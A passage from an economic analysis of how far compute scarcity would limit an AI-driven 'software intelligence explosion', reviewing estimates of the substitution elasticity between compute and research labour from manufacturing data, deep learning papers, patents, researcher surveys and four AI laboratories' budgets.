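They then recorded 71 features of the studies' data and methods to see which affected the estimates. Comparisons between countries gave higher elasticities than comparisons between industries. Estimates were also higher when the method ignored the relationship between the amount of capital and its price, for instance by looking only at how firms respond to wages. When they gave more weight to the methods they considered best, the average fell to 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 0.6. They acknowledge that the choice of best methods is subjective, but say that preferring industry data to country data and including the evidence on capital's price is enough to arrive at 0.3.

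By this standard, Karabarbounis and Neiman were right to use the price of capital but wrong to compare countries. Gechert and colleagues also found that assumptions about technical change had little systematic effect on the published estimates. Those assumptions could still matter, because the same assumption can raise one study's estimate and lower another's without changing the average.

The table applies some of these elasticities to an AI laboratory with constant compute and γ at one half.

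| Source of the estimate | σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gechert and colleagues, preferred methods | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Gechert and colleagues, corrected for publication bias | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Oberfield and Raval, manufacturing in 2007 | 0.54 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Oberfield and Raval, 2014 version used by Epoch AI | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Gechert and colleagues, uncorrected average | 0.9 | 17 | 512 |
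| Karabarbounis and Neiman | 1.25 | 96 | no ceiling |

Epoch's choice was therefore fairly favourable to a software explosion. Gechert and colleagues' preferred estimate implies that a thousandfold increase in research labour would speed up AI research by a third at most. Forethought used a range of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15 (σ from about 0.45 to 0.87), which excludes both this estimate and Karabarbounis and Neiman's.

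### Short-run and long-run substitution

Forethought objects that many of these estimates measure only what happens soon after a change. It cites a hypothesis that Charles Jones proposed in 2003. If a factory suddenly has twice as many workers and the same machines, the workers get in each other's way. Given enough time, managers can reorganise the factory and engineers can invent processes that need fewer machines per worker. Each known technique might allow hardly any substitution, but a firm that can develop and choose among many techniques can substitute far more. In Jones's model the short-run elasticity is below 1 and the long-run elasticity is exactly 1.

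Oberfield and Raval found some evidence of slow adjustment. When they followed the same plants over time, the elasticity was 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. They also considered inventors who respond to higher wages by developing technology suited to the new mix of inputs. In their model, this response moves the elasticity closer to 1 but never above it.

However, the objection is weaker against the 0.7 that Epoch used, because that figure already describes a long-run response. Local wage differences in the US last for decades (the correlation between wages in 1990 and 2000 was 0.93), so factories have had plenty of time to adapt to them. The estimate leaves out only new technology that becomes available to the whole country at once.

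Forethought adds that the Cobb-Douglas function describes long-run growth well. The function is attractive mainly because it keeps the shares of income going to capital and labour constant, as they roughly were for much of the twentieth century. But as Karabarbounis and Neiman note, constant shares can arise at any elasticity if technical progress makes only labour more efficient. Constant shares are therefore weak evidence that the long-run elasticity is 1.

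If Jones is right, the speed of reorganisation matters. Forethought suggests that AI researchers who think very quickly could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks instead of years, so the short run might hardly matter. This is plausible for changes that mostly take thought and programming, such as rewriting the software that schedules experiments, but less so for new research methods. A laboratory that wants to rely on small experiments must first check that their results hold in large ones, and those checks use the same scarce compute.

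### From factories to laboratories

Economists can apply the same method to AI companies' spending, but suitable data are scarce. Oberfield and Raval had data on over 180,000 plants and hundreds of local labour markets, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Those companies compete for the same researchers and buy similar chips, so an economist would struggle to find wage differences with an outside cause, such as good weather that keeps wages low in some towns.

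The manufacturing estimates themselves are harder to apply to AI research, because experiments produce information rather than goods. An AI researcher can sometimes learn about a large model by training a small one, but a manufacturer can't supply a miniature washing machine in place of a full-size one. Forethought argues that σ is probably higher in AI research than in manufacturing, both for this reason and because it thinks the limits on research speed implied by the manufacturing estimates are implausibly low.

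The reallocation between factories might have a counterpart in AI research. Some research directions, such as better prompting or software tools for existing models, need less compute than new training methods. A laboratory with abundant labour could shift towards them, much as customers shift towards factories with lower costs. In theory, the effect can be large. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1955 result by the economist Hendrik Houthakker, who showed that an economy can have an overall elasticity of 1 even if no individual plant can substitute at all. But the effect depends on how well one kind of progress can replace another. If better prompting soon stops producing gains and further gains require new training methods, shifting researchers to prompting won't help for long.

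Manufacturing data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but manufacturing data can't be used to check them.

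Borrowing σ also leaves the compute weight γ unknown. A reader's comment on the forum version of Forethought's article gives the example of a field with today's chips but only one slow researcher. If γ were set to one half there, with σ at about 0.7, even billions of superintelligent AI researchers could make progress only a few times faster. This is absurd, because real laboratories already work far faster than that one person could. The CES function avoids this mistake only with a different γ. If a laboratory where γ is one half and σ is about 0.71 lost 99.9% of its labour, γ at the new starting point would be only 0.06, and unlimited labour could raise research effort about 1,200-fold instead of 5.7-fold. The ceiling therefore depends on how scarce labour already is, which the manufacturing estimate doesn't measure.

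The most serious problem is that the prediction extrapolates far beyond the data. According to Forethought, studies often estimate the elasticity in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A thousandfold increase in AI labour is about ten doublings, and a millionfold increase is about twenty. The CES function assumes that σ is constant across that whole range. If σ were 0.7 near the present mix but rose above 1 after the third doubling, the ceiling would disappear, yet data from a twofold range would look much the same. The elasticity could just as well fall once researchers had used up the easy ways to save compute.

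AI's own history covers a much wider range. The same forum comment estimates that experimental compute grew by around eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, while research labour grew by three or four. This implies that compute per unit of labour rose at least 10,000-fold. If σ had been 0.7 throughout, technical change had been unbiased and spending had begun evenly split, compute's share of spending would have fallen to about 2%. But in 2025 MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff. So either the manufacturing elasticity is wrong for AI, or new tools and methods have greatly increased how much compute each researcher can use productively.

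## Estimates from research budgets and deep learning papers

Two papers had estimated σ for research itself before Erdil and Barnett borrowed a figure from manufacturing. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied deep learning papers and found values close to 1. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) studied patents across the US economy and found values of 0.7 to 0.8. Neither paper measured the trade-off between experimental compute and labour inside an AI laboratory.

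### Compute and scientists in computer vision

Besiroglu and colleagues wanted to know how much faster the economy would grow if the rest of science adopted deep learning. To work this out, they needed to know how much compute and scientists each contribute to progress in deep learning. They used 136 models published between 2012 and 2021, of which 96 classify images from the ImageNet dataset and 40 detect objects in images from the MS COCO dataset.

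They measured progress by the odds of a correct answer. Suppose the models that other papers were then using as a baseline were right 75% of the time, and a new model is right 80%. The odds rise from 3 to 4, so the technology has improved by a third.

For compute, the economists estimated the number of arithmetic operations in each model's final training run. Scientists were harder to measure, because counting a paper's authors doesn't measure how good they are. The economists therefore trained a neural network on 49,251 machine learning papers to predict each paper's citations and the prestige of its journal or conference. The network's inputs were mostly facts about the authors, such as their earlier publications and their institutions' grants. It compressed these inputs into a single number, which became the measure of the team's human capital. On new papers, this number predicted more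 than 55% of the variation in citations and prestige, four to five times as much as common measures such as the authors' earlier citations.

The economists then fitted the equation

g = B × S^a × C^b

where g is the improvement over the baseline, S is human capital and C is training compute. B is the same for all models from the same year, and represents the knowledge available to everyone in the field. The exponents a and b are the output elasticities of scientists and compute. The ranges in the table come from versions with and without an additional time trend.

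| Task | Output elasticity of compute | Output elasticity of scientists | Implied compute share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% |
| Both together | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% |

For both tasks together, doubling compute is associated with 11–13% more progress, and doubling human capital with 21–23% more. A cost-minimising team would spend a share b/(a + b) of its budget on compute. In most fields of US science and engineering, universities spend less than 20% of their research budgets on equipment.

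This share corresponds to the compute weight γ, so the study also estimates γ. If γ is 0.35 instead of 0.5, the returns to research required for an explosion at σ = 1 fall from 2 to about 1.5.

### Testing whether σ is 1

The equation is a Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that σ is 1. Growth economists often make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics. The equation becomes linear in logarithms, and a and b are the same at every mix of inputs, so they give the spending share directly.

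The assumption matters for the paper's conclusions. In its growth model, research capital always grows about twice as fast as the number of scientists. If σ were 0.71 and compute's share began at 35%, a 100-fold rise in compute per scientist would reduce that share to 8%. Deep learning would then raise economic growth by much less than Besiroglu and colleagues predicted.

They tested the assumption by switching to a CES function, which they approximated by adding one term to the equation:

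log g ≈ log B + a log S + b log C + ½ρab(log S − log C)²

At σ = 1 the last term disappears. If σ is below 1, the term is negative and lowers the predicted progress of models with unusually little or unusually much compute for the size and quality of their team. This is therefore a test of whether returns diminish as the mix of compute and labour becomes more lopsided. With γ at 0.35 and σ at 1, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies research effort by 2.2. With the same γ and σ at 0.71, four successive tenfold increases, starting from a hundredth of the typical amount of compute, multiply research effort by 4.8, 2.9, 1.8 and 1.3.

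Besiroglu and colleagues estimated σ 10,000 times for each of the six versions of their model, using a new random sample drawn from their data each time. They plotted the results as curves but did not list a value of σ for each version. They describe the estimates as "very tightly clustered around unity", and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

Whether σ is slightly above or slightly below 1 hardly matters in practice. With γ at 0.35, unlimited labour could still raise research effort about 460 million-fold if σ is 0.95, and a thousandfold increase in labour would raise it about 90-fold if σ is 1. So if these results applied to AI laboratories, a shortage of compute would weaken the software feedback loop but would not soon stop it.

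There are several reasons to doubt that they apply. One is that the human capital score has no natural unit, and the choice of units can change the estimate of σ in this kind of regression. Suppose the true σ is 0.71, compute figures are around 10^18 operations, and human capital scores are around 1. The linear terms in the equation then absorb much of the curvature, and the formula gives a σ just above 1. Economists can avoid this by first dividing each input by its average, as Growiec and colleagues did. Besiroglu and colleagues don't mention doing this, so some of the clustering around 1 may come from the units.

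The larger problem is that C is training compute, while the bottleneck argument is about experimental compute. The paper points out that researchers usually make many smaller trial runs before the final one. If trial runs always used the same multiple of the final run's compute, leaving them out would not bias the elasticities, but nobody knows whether they do.

The measure of progress also differs from algorithmic efficiency. A team can often get a more accurate model by training a larger version of a known design, without discovering anything. In earlier work, Thompson and others found that compute explained 71% of the variation in performance on ImageNet. The σ in this study therefore describes how well a stronger team can make up for a smaller final training run when the goal is a high score. It doesn't describe how well a million AI researchers could make up for missing experiments in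 the search for better algorithms, which is more relevant to an intelligence explosion.

One advantage of these data over the manufacturing data is that the human capital score is meant to capture the quality of a team. But the score is based on citations and prestige, and it can't be converted into a number of AI researchers.

### Research capital across the US economy

Growiec and colleagues were responding to a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, who argued that ideas are getting harder to find. The number of US researchers had risen sharply since the Second World War, yet productivity had not grown any faster. Growiec and colleagues thought this comparison left out an important input, the capital that researchers work with, such as computers, telescopes and particle colliders.

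They estimated a CES function for the US from 1968 to 2019, with the number of new patent applications as output. They measured labour using surveys of people in occupations such as scientist, engineer and programmer. For capital, they added up past R&D investment and assumed that the stock depreciated by 15% a year.

This measure covers more than laboratory equipment. The US national accounts treat research itself, including researchers' pay, as an investment, so much of this "capital" is the accumulated result of earlier research. The paper's discussion of depreciation reflects this. It mentions that a company's R&D may lose value when competitors copy it, which doesn't apply to equipment such as a telescope.

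To identify σ, they estimated two equations together. The first is the CES function, which relates patents to capital and labour. The second describes how research spending divides between the two inputs:

log(spending on capital / spending on labour) = constant + ρ × log(effective capital / effective labour)

"Effective" means each quantity is multiplied by its own productivity. For example, if σ is 0.79 and effective capital doubles relative to effective labour, spending on capital falls by 17% relative to spending on labour. The same ρ has to fit both the patent data and the spending data, which restricts it more than either would alone. However, the spending on capital is itself an estimate, based on a rental price equal to the real interest rate on ten-year government bonds plus the 15% depreciation.

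Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez showed that σ cannot be recovered without some assumption about technology, and using two equations does not change this. Growiec and colleagues tried several such assumptions, and their estimates varied widely.

| Assumption about productivity | σ |
|---|---|
| Both inputs improve at the same steady rate | 0.84 |
| Only labour improves, at a changing rate | 2.53 |
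| Each input improves at its own steady rate | 0.74 |
| Each input improves at its own changing rate | 0.99 |
| Labour improves steadily, capital's productivity follows a wave | 0.76–0.79 |

They preferred the last version because it fitted the data much better. In this version, the productivity of research labour grows by 1.1% a year, while that of research capital falls until the early 1980s, rises until the 2000s and then levels off. They note that the rise coincides with the spread of computers and the internet.

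The better fit is reasonable but not decisive evidence for the wave. A flexible curve can also fit changes in the number of patents that had other causes, and patent applications surged from the mid-1980s. The authors acknowledge that companies may have become more inclined to patent inventions. If that caused part of the surge, the model wrongly attributes that part to more productive capital.

The estimate varied less when they kept the wave and changed the data. With other measures of labour and capital, σ was between 0.64 and 0.84. It was about 0.6 when they replaced patents with the growth of total factor productivity (output per combined unit of ordinary capital and labour). With highly cited patents, the better-fitting versions gave estimates of 0.5 to 0.8.

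If σ is 0.7 to 0.8, the severity of the bottleneck depends on capital's weight, for which the authors had no reliable data. They first set the weight at one third, which gave a σ of 0.79. With capital fixed, unlimited labour could then raise research output 67-fold, and a thousandfold increase in labour could raise it 23-fold. When they estimated the weight instead, they got 0.42 and a σ of 0.76, which lowers those gains to 16-fold and 10-fold.

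Growiec and colleagues concluded that research is held back by a growing scarcity of capital, and that ideas are not getting harder to find. If so, studies that count only researchers have underestimated φ, the exponent that describes how past discoveries affect later ones, because they attribute the effects of scarce equipment to ideas becoming harder to find. But this conclusion depends on using patents to measure research output. With total factor productivity as the measure, the productivity of both capital and labour falls over time, much as Bloom and Jones would expect. The evidence that capital and labour are complements is therefore stronger than the evidence about φ.

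### Why the two estimates differ

| | Besiroglu and colleagues | Growiec and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Compute in the final training run | Accumulated R&D investment |
| Labour | Score for the team's human capital | Work in research-related occupations |
| Output | Improvement in a model's accuracy | Patent applications |
| Range of the data | Compute varies 10,000-fold for image classification and 100-fold for object detection | Capital per unit of labour roughly doubles |
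| σ | Close to 1 | 0.7–0.8 |

The two results are compatible because they describe different inputs and outputs. Compute may be easier to replace than research capital in general. A good programmer can often get the same result from fewer chips, but a biologist can't make up for a missing microscope by thinking harder. Both values of σ could also be wrong, since each depends heavily on technical choices.

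The deep learning study is more relevant to AI research, and its data cover a wider range. In Growiec and colleagues' US data, capital per unit of research labour grew by only about 1.3% a year, so it took half a century to double. Forethought's objection to extrapolating from a twofold range therefore applies to their estimate as much as to the manufacturing studies. The deep learning data span a 10,000-fold range, but much of that comes from the growth of training runs over the decade, and the regressions mostly compare models from the same year, so the data's advantage is smaller than it looks.

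Neither study used the budgets of the companies that train the most capable models. Whitfill and Wu's later estimate was the first to cover these companies, but it was not the first estimate of σ for research, or even for deep learning.

The US data also come from a period, 1968 to 2019, when capital per researcher was rising. If AI systems take over research while the number of chips stays constant, compute per researcher will fall sharply, and this is the case that matters for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase in labour would reduce it by a factor of a thousand, and no country's research has ever gone through a change like that.

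## Inferring the elasticity from a limit on research speed

In Forethought's article on compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson asked how fast AI software could improve if a laboratory had trillions of superintelligent AI researchers but only today's compute. He then looked for the values of ρ that would allow that speed, instead of extrapolating from past data.

### From a maximum speed to ρ

The method runs the ceiling formula backwards. If M is the speed of research with unlimited labour and constant compute, as a multiple of today's speed, then

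M = γ^(1/ρ), so ρ = log γ / log M

Davidson sets the compute weight γ at one half. Laboratories pay the best researchers very high salaries and also want more compute, so Davidson infers that neither input is close to worthless at the margin. A maximum speed of 10 then gives ρ = log 0.5 / log 10 ≈ −0.30.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed, if γ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 |
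| −0.15 | 0.87 | 100 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | no limit |

Davidson considers a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and doubts that it is below 30-fold. The first judgement rules out a ρ below −0.3, and the second makes a ρ below −0.2 unlikely. Forethought therefore concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which is higher than nearly all the economic estimates it cites.

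That range is narrow, even though the maximum speed is a guess, because ρ changes little when the guess changes a lot. Two people who put the maximum speed at 100 and 1,000 get values of ρ only 0.05 apart, yet they disagree tenfold about how fast research could go.

The method also works only if "unlimited" means a very large but finite workforce. Infinitely many AI researchers could simulate experiments in their heads, so the maximum speed would be infinite and ρ could not be negative.

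### Why Davidson expects a high maximum

Davidson's view draws on conversations with AI researchers about what a laboratory could do with abundant labour. Such a laboratory could save compute by running smaller, shorter and better designed experiments, and it could also find much better ideas to test.

Davidson also objects to the CES function itself. When its inputs are complements, the scarcest one limits the pace of research. But a laboratory may have several routes to better AI and need only one that uses little compute.

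It is easy to reach a factor of 10 by listing ways to save compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, listed several for an AI system that matches the best human coders, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough to run in large numbers. They guessed that moving compute quickly to the most urgent project would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3, running smaller experiments by 1.2 to 2, reducing waste by 1.2 to 2, and running more elaborate experiments by 1.1 to 1.5. Their combined estimate was 5.8, after a small deduction because copies of one AI share the same blind spots.

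When they extended the list to an AI that also matches the best human researchers, the product came to 417. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead, which was close to the results of two survey-based methods.

Lists like this probably overstate the gains because the savings overlap. For example, a laboratory can't save compute by stopping an experiment early if it has already decided not to run it. The same problem appeared in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, which questioned five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Their direct estimates of how much abundant AI labour would speed up AI progress averaged about a factor of 5, but their separate estimates for each source of improvement multiplied to about 14.

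### What researchers' guesses imply for ρ

Those five people were considering a finite increase in labour, in which each employee had 30 AI copies working 30 times as fast, or 900 times as much labour. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, doubled the answers to get the effect on software alone, since they attribute about half of recent AI progress to growing compute. Combining this with other evidence, they estimated a speed-up between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

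With γ at one half, if 900 times the labour makes research 8 times as fast, ρ is about −0.26. But Davidson and Houlden also assume that 30 researchers working in parallel are worth only about 8 working one after another. With that adjustment, the same speed-up implies a ρ of about −0.18, just inside Davidson's preferred range. Their full range of speed-ups, from 2 to 32 times, implies a ρ between about −1 and 0.2, so these guesses are compatible with anything from strong complements to mild substitutes.

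Kokotajlo and Lifland ran the survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites. It asked about the effect of having better researchers, not more of them. The eight were friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and they answered between November 2024 and March 2025. Their median estimate of the gain from having only the best researchers, instead of only median ones, was 6.25, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. They attribute a factor of 3.25 to choosing better experiments.

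A real company already has some of its best people, so it would gain less than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that it would gain a factor of 2.5, which is half of the survey's answer on a logarithmic scale (2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25). If ρ were −0.4 and the maximum speed about 5.7, bringing all staff up to the level of the best humans would leave only another factor of 2.3 for superhuman ability, faster thinking and an unlimited number of workers. The survey was small, but anyone who trusts it has some reason to expect a higher maximum speed.

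### The chance of an explosion

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, allowing for compute bottlenecks. He uses Forethought's definition, which is a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute in less than a year. The probability is a tentative judgement, not derived from the CES formula.

Davidson and Houlden assume that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. If software is responsible for half of that growth in logarithmic terms, software alone would take ten years to produce a 100,000-fold rise. To fit this into one year, as Davidson's definition requires, research would have to average ten times its present speed. A maximum below ten times the present speed would therefore make his explosion impossible unless ideas got easier to find.

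If ρ is −0.2, the maximum of 32 is higher than the average speed needed. But the average would still be too low if the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the time it takes to approach the maximum together kept it below about a third of that maximum.

Davidson and Houlden later simulated an explosion with σ set to 1, so their model has no compute ceiling. They found a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of overall AI progress would happen in one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten would. A 100,000-fold rise is about five years of progress at the recent rate, so its probability in their model is between 20% and 60%. Davidson's earlier estimate of 10–40% is a little lower, which is expected if a compute ceiling is possible.

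### The ceiling depends on compute's share

The conversion from speed to ρ also depends on γ, and one half may be too low. Some estimates put compute at about two thirds of research spending. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, presents a forecasting model that gives labour a weight of 12–35%, which leaves 65–88% for compute. Thomas Kwa, who wrote it, describes the model's parameters as educated guesses.

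Forethought doesn't calculate the maximum speed for other values of γ, but it follows from the formula. If γ is two thirds, the maximum speed is 7.6 when ρ is −0.2 and 2.8 when ρ is −0.4. The lower end of Davidson's preferred range would then imply a maximum that Davidson rejects. The next table instead holds the maximum speed constant and shows the ρ it implies. The first column of results uses a compute weight close to Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate for computer vision.

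| Maximum speed | ρ if γ is 0.35 | ρ if γ is 0.5 | ρ if γ is 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.46 | −0.30 | −0.18 |
| 30 | −0.31 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| 100 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

So someone who is sure that the maximum is at least 30 should put ρ above −0.12 if compute has a weight of two thirds, but could accept −0.3 if the weight is 0.35. An estimate of ρ from this method means little without the γ used to derive it. It would be a mistake, for example, to combine Davidson's −0.2 with a compute share from company accounts.

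If two laboratories have the same maximum research speed, γ still affects how quickly they approach it as labour grows. Suppose both can reach at most 32 times their current speed. A thousandfold rise in labour makes research about 10 times as fast if γ is one half, but only 5.7 times as fast if γ is two thirds.

### The AI Futures Project's choice

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a later, more detailed model from Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, which combines coding labour with experimental compute in a CES function. According to METR, the median estimate of ρ is about −0.15, and the plausible range includes 0.

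The group relies on much the same kind of judgement as Davidson. One of its inputs is the speed of research with unlimited coding labour, with a 90% range of 2 to about 200 times the present speed. If γ is one half, that range would correspond to a ρ between −1 and −0.13.

Kwa asked Lifland why the group didn't use a Cobb-Douglas function, where ρ is 0. Lifland answered that unlimited compute would then produce unlimited progress even if labour stayed constant, which is implausible. His argument applies Davidson's method to compute instead of labour, because a negative ρ limits how much progress either input can produce alone.

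Kwa doesn't find the Cobb-Douglas result so implausible. Kwa thinks developers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and might then find algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. Kwa also notes that the choice of ρ makes little difference while the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold, as it does over the period the model covers. With γ at one half, a 10-fold rise in labour speeds up research by a factor of 2.9 if ρ is −0.15 and 3.2 if ρ is 0. For a 100-fold rise, the factors are 6.8 and 10. METR (2026) later described Cobb-Douglas as similar to what the AI Futures Project assumes, which is fair for changes of this size.

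The −0.15 is not directly comparable with Davidson's range, because the two models define labour differently. Davidson's L includes all the thinking that goes into research. In the AI Futures Project's model, the labour inside the CES function is only coding. The model then multiplies the result by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Adding coders can raise research speed only up to a limit, but better taste could raise it beyond that limit. Kokotajlo and Lifland think taste alone could eventually improve research at least a thousandfold over the best humans.

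This difference explains how the group can expect a shortage of compute to make coding automation less and less useful but still consider a very fast explosion possible. In the fastest scenarios, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. These scenarios depend less on the elasticity than on the assumption that taste multiplies the value of every experiment, however few there are.

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs that put new software into use, which makes very fast explosions less likely in its model. Lifland also raised two estimates related to research taste after seeing early results from a forthcoming evaluation. The update's list of changes doesn't include one to ρ.

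### The same argument with less compute

The forum comment that imagined a field with one slow researcher also describes the reverse case, a world where AI companies have today's staff but their only computer is a person with an abacus. If someone in that world set γ to one half and ρ to −0.4, the formula would absurdly imply that an unlimited supply of modern chips could make AI research only about six times as fast.

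Davidson replied that another AI researcher would be worth almost nothing in that world, so γ would be close to 1. This answers the extreme case well, but a milder case is harder to dismiss. Suppose a laboratory with a γ of 0.5 and a ρ of −0.4 lost 99% of its compute and kept its staff. Its γ would rise to 0.86, and unlimited superintelligent researchers could then speed up its work by only about 45%.

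According to the comment, AI developers had about a hundredth of their 2025 compute three or four years earlier. They also had fewer staff, but even with a quarter of the staff, the maximum speed-up would still be only 1.8-fold. It is hard to believe that the best imaginable researchers could have done so little with the chips of 2021 or 2022. Even a tenfold speed-up for the laboratory that lost 99% of its compute would require ρ to be above −0.17. Davidson found this historical argument persuasive against the simple CES model and moved further towards a ρ above −0.2. The argument is weaker if the scarce input is frontier experiments instead of raw compute.

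Davidson and Houlden mention a related thought experiment about a laboratory with 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. If ρ is 0 and γ is one half, this laboratory's research would be 30 times slower than today's, and 900 times more labour would make today's laboratories 30 times faster. If ρ is −0.4, the smaller laboratory's research would be almost 190 times slower, but the extra labour would make today's laboratories less than 5 times faster. Today's laboratories would then have almost as much labour as they could use, which may seem an unlikely coincidence.

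It needn't be a coincidence, however. If compute and labour are complements, companies will deliberately keep them roughly in balance, because they have no reason to hire researchers who lack the compute to run experiments, or to buy chips that nobody has time to use. A large increase in either one alone will then add little. The thought experiment is therefore weaker evidence against a low ρ than it first appears.

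### If the maximum really is low

A sceptic can accept Davidson's algebra but reject the first step, the assumed limit on research speed. If unlimited researchers could speed up software progress only threefold or fivefold, ρ is −0.63 or −0.43 with γ at one half. Forethought considers this a viable argument for sceptics and worth exploring. The lowest answers from the five employees were about 1.5 or 2 for overall AI progress, so at least one person with direct experience expected 900 times as much labour to have a small effect.

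The best reason to expect a low maximum is that experiments take time. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and each takes a week, they can complete at most 52 steps in a year. Davidson accepts that this will slow research somewhat but doubts that it would prevent a tenfold speed-up. A similar limit in other sciences would make it pointless to expand research beyond a certain size, which Davidson says has never happened.

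But even if the sceptic is right about the waiting time, σ could be high. More chips wouldn't help a laboratory that has to wait a week for each result, unless they made the experiments run faster. Someone who observed that the laboratory's research could go at most five times as fast would calculate a ρ of −0.43, although compute and labour might be close substitutes in everything except the waiting. Davidson's method attributes the whole limit on research speed to a shortage of compute, so it can give too low a value of ρ even when the guess about the maximum speed is correct.

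## Four AI laboratories, 2014 to 2024: compute and labour as substitutes

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four companies that train leading AI models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their baseline estimate is 2.58. If γ is one half, a thousandfold rise in research labour would then raise research effort about 330-fold without any more chips, so a shortage of compute would hardly slow a software intelligence explosion. When they used a second model, which counts experiments relative to the size of the largest training runs, the same data suggested that compute and labour are almost perfect complements.

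### From cost minimisation to a regression

An AI company has to decide how large a model to train, how much compute to use for serving customers, how much research to do, and what mix of compute and staff is cheapest for that research. Whitfill and Wu use only the last of these choices. If w is the wage, H is the number of staff, r is the price of a unit of compute and K is the number of units used for research, the company minimises wH + rK while keeping research effort F(K, H) at the level it wants.

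The CES formula for a cost-minimising firm, K/L = [γ/(1 − γ) × p_L/p_K]^σ, then applies. Taking logarithms, with H for labour and w/r for the price ratio, gives the equation that Whitfill and Wu estimate:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ ln(w/r)

The first term on the right is a constant, so if we plot ln(K/H) against ln(w/r) for each company in each year, the slope of the best-fitting line is σ. Whitfill and Wu also give each company its own constant (a "firm fixed effect"), in case some companies always use more compute per employee than others. The slope then depends only on changes within each company over time.

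Research effort no longer appears in the equation, so Whitfill and Wu do not need to measure research progress. This is an advantage over Besiroglu and colleagues, who had to use model accuracy, and Growiec and colleagues, who had to use patents, since both measures are questionable. But Whitfill and Wu have to assume that the companies chose the cheapest mix every year and could not influence prices. They also assume that humans did all the research before 2025, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

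### Where the numbers come from

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Those ranges give 25 observations, each for one company in one year, but the paper's tables report 27. The equation needs four quantities for each observation, and the companies publish hardly any of them.

Staff numbers come from PitchBook, a business data company, which doesn't separate researchers and engineers from people in sales or operations. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that the proportions stayed constant. That is doubtful for OpenAI, which was a nonprofit laboratory in 2016 and had a mass-market product by the end of 2022. If researchers fell from 80% to 40% of the staff while compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher would have grown by a factor twice as large as compute per employee did. The true σ would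 then be 0.3 higher than the estimate.

The best source for wages is the companies' financial statements, which give total spending on staff. These exist for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, 13 observations in all. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used the pay of a mid-level research scientist, taken from job advertisements, news reports and websites that collect salaries. They assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. If shares in the company became a larger part of pay over the decade, as seems likely, true wages rose faster than the data show and the estimate of σ is too high.

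The price of compute is the rent each company's cloud provider charges for graphics chips, divided by the number of operations the chips can perform. Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used in each year. For example, they assumed OpenAI used Nvidia's A100 in 2022 and its successor, the H100, in 2024. Rents may also not reflect what these companies actually pay, because DeepMind belongs to Google and OpenAI got its computing power from Microsoft, a major investor.

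Research compute is the least reliably measured variable. Whitfill and Wu used Epoch AI's database to add up the training compute of each company's notable models in each year, and reused the previous year's figure when a company released no major model. They then assumed that research compute was one third of that total for every company in every year, because OpenAI reportedly had that ratio in 2024.

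This method produces figures that are far too low. A reader of an early online version calculated that it gives OpenAI about 1.3 × 10^25 operations of research compute for 2023 and 2024 together, which would cost about $30 million. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

Whitfill replied that an undercount need not affect σ. If true research compute is always 30 times the recorded figure, every point on the graph is too low by the same distance and the slope doesn't change. This is correct, but it requires the size of the undercount to be unrelated to the relative price of compute, and both could easily have changed over the decade.

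A rough check suggests that published models undercounted the laboratories' compute more in the early years, which would make the σ estimate of 2.58 too high. Suppose compute became 100 times cheaper relative to wages between 2014 and 2024. If σ is 2.58, spending on compute rose about 1,500-fold relative to spending on staff. A laboratory that spent equal amounts on the two in 2024 would then have spent less than 0.1% of its research budget on compute in 2014, which is hard to believe of a company whose work was training neural networks. More likely, the models published in those early years were small demonstrations that accounted for very little of the compute in use. If the undercount shrank tenfold over the decade, the estimate of σ falls to about 2.1.

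### The estimate of 2.58

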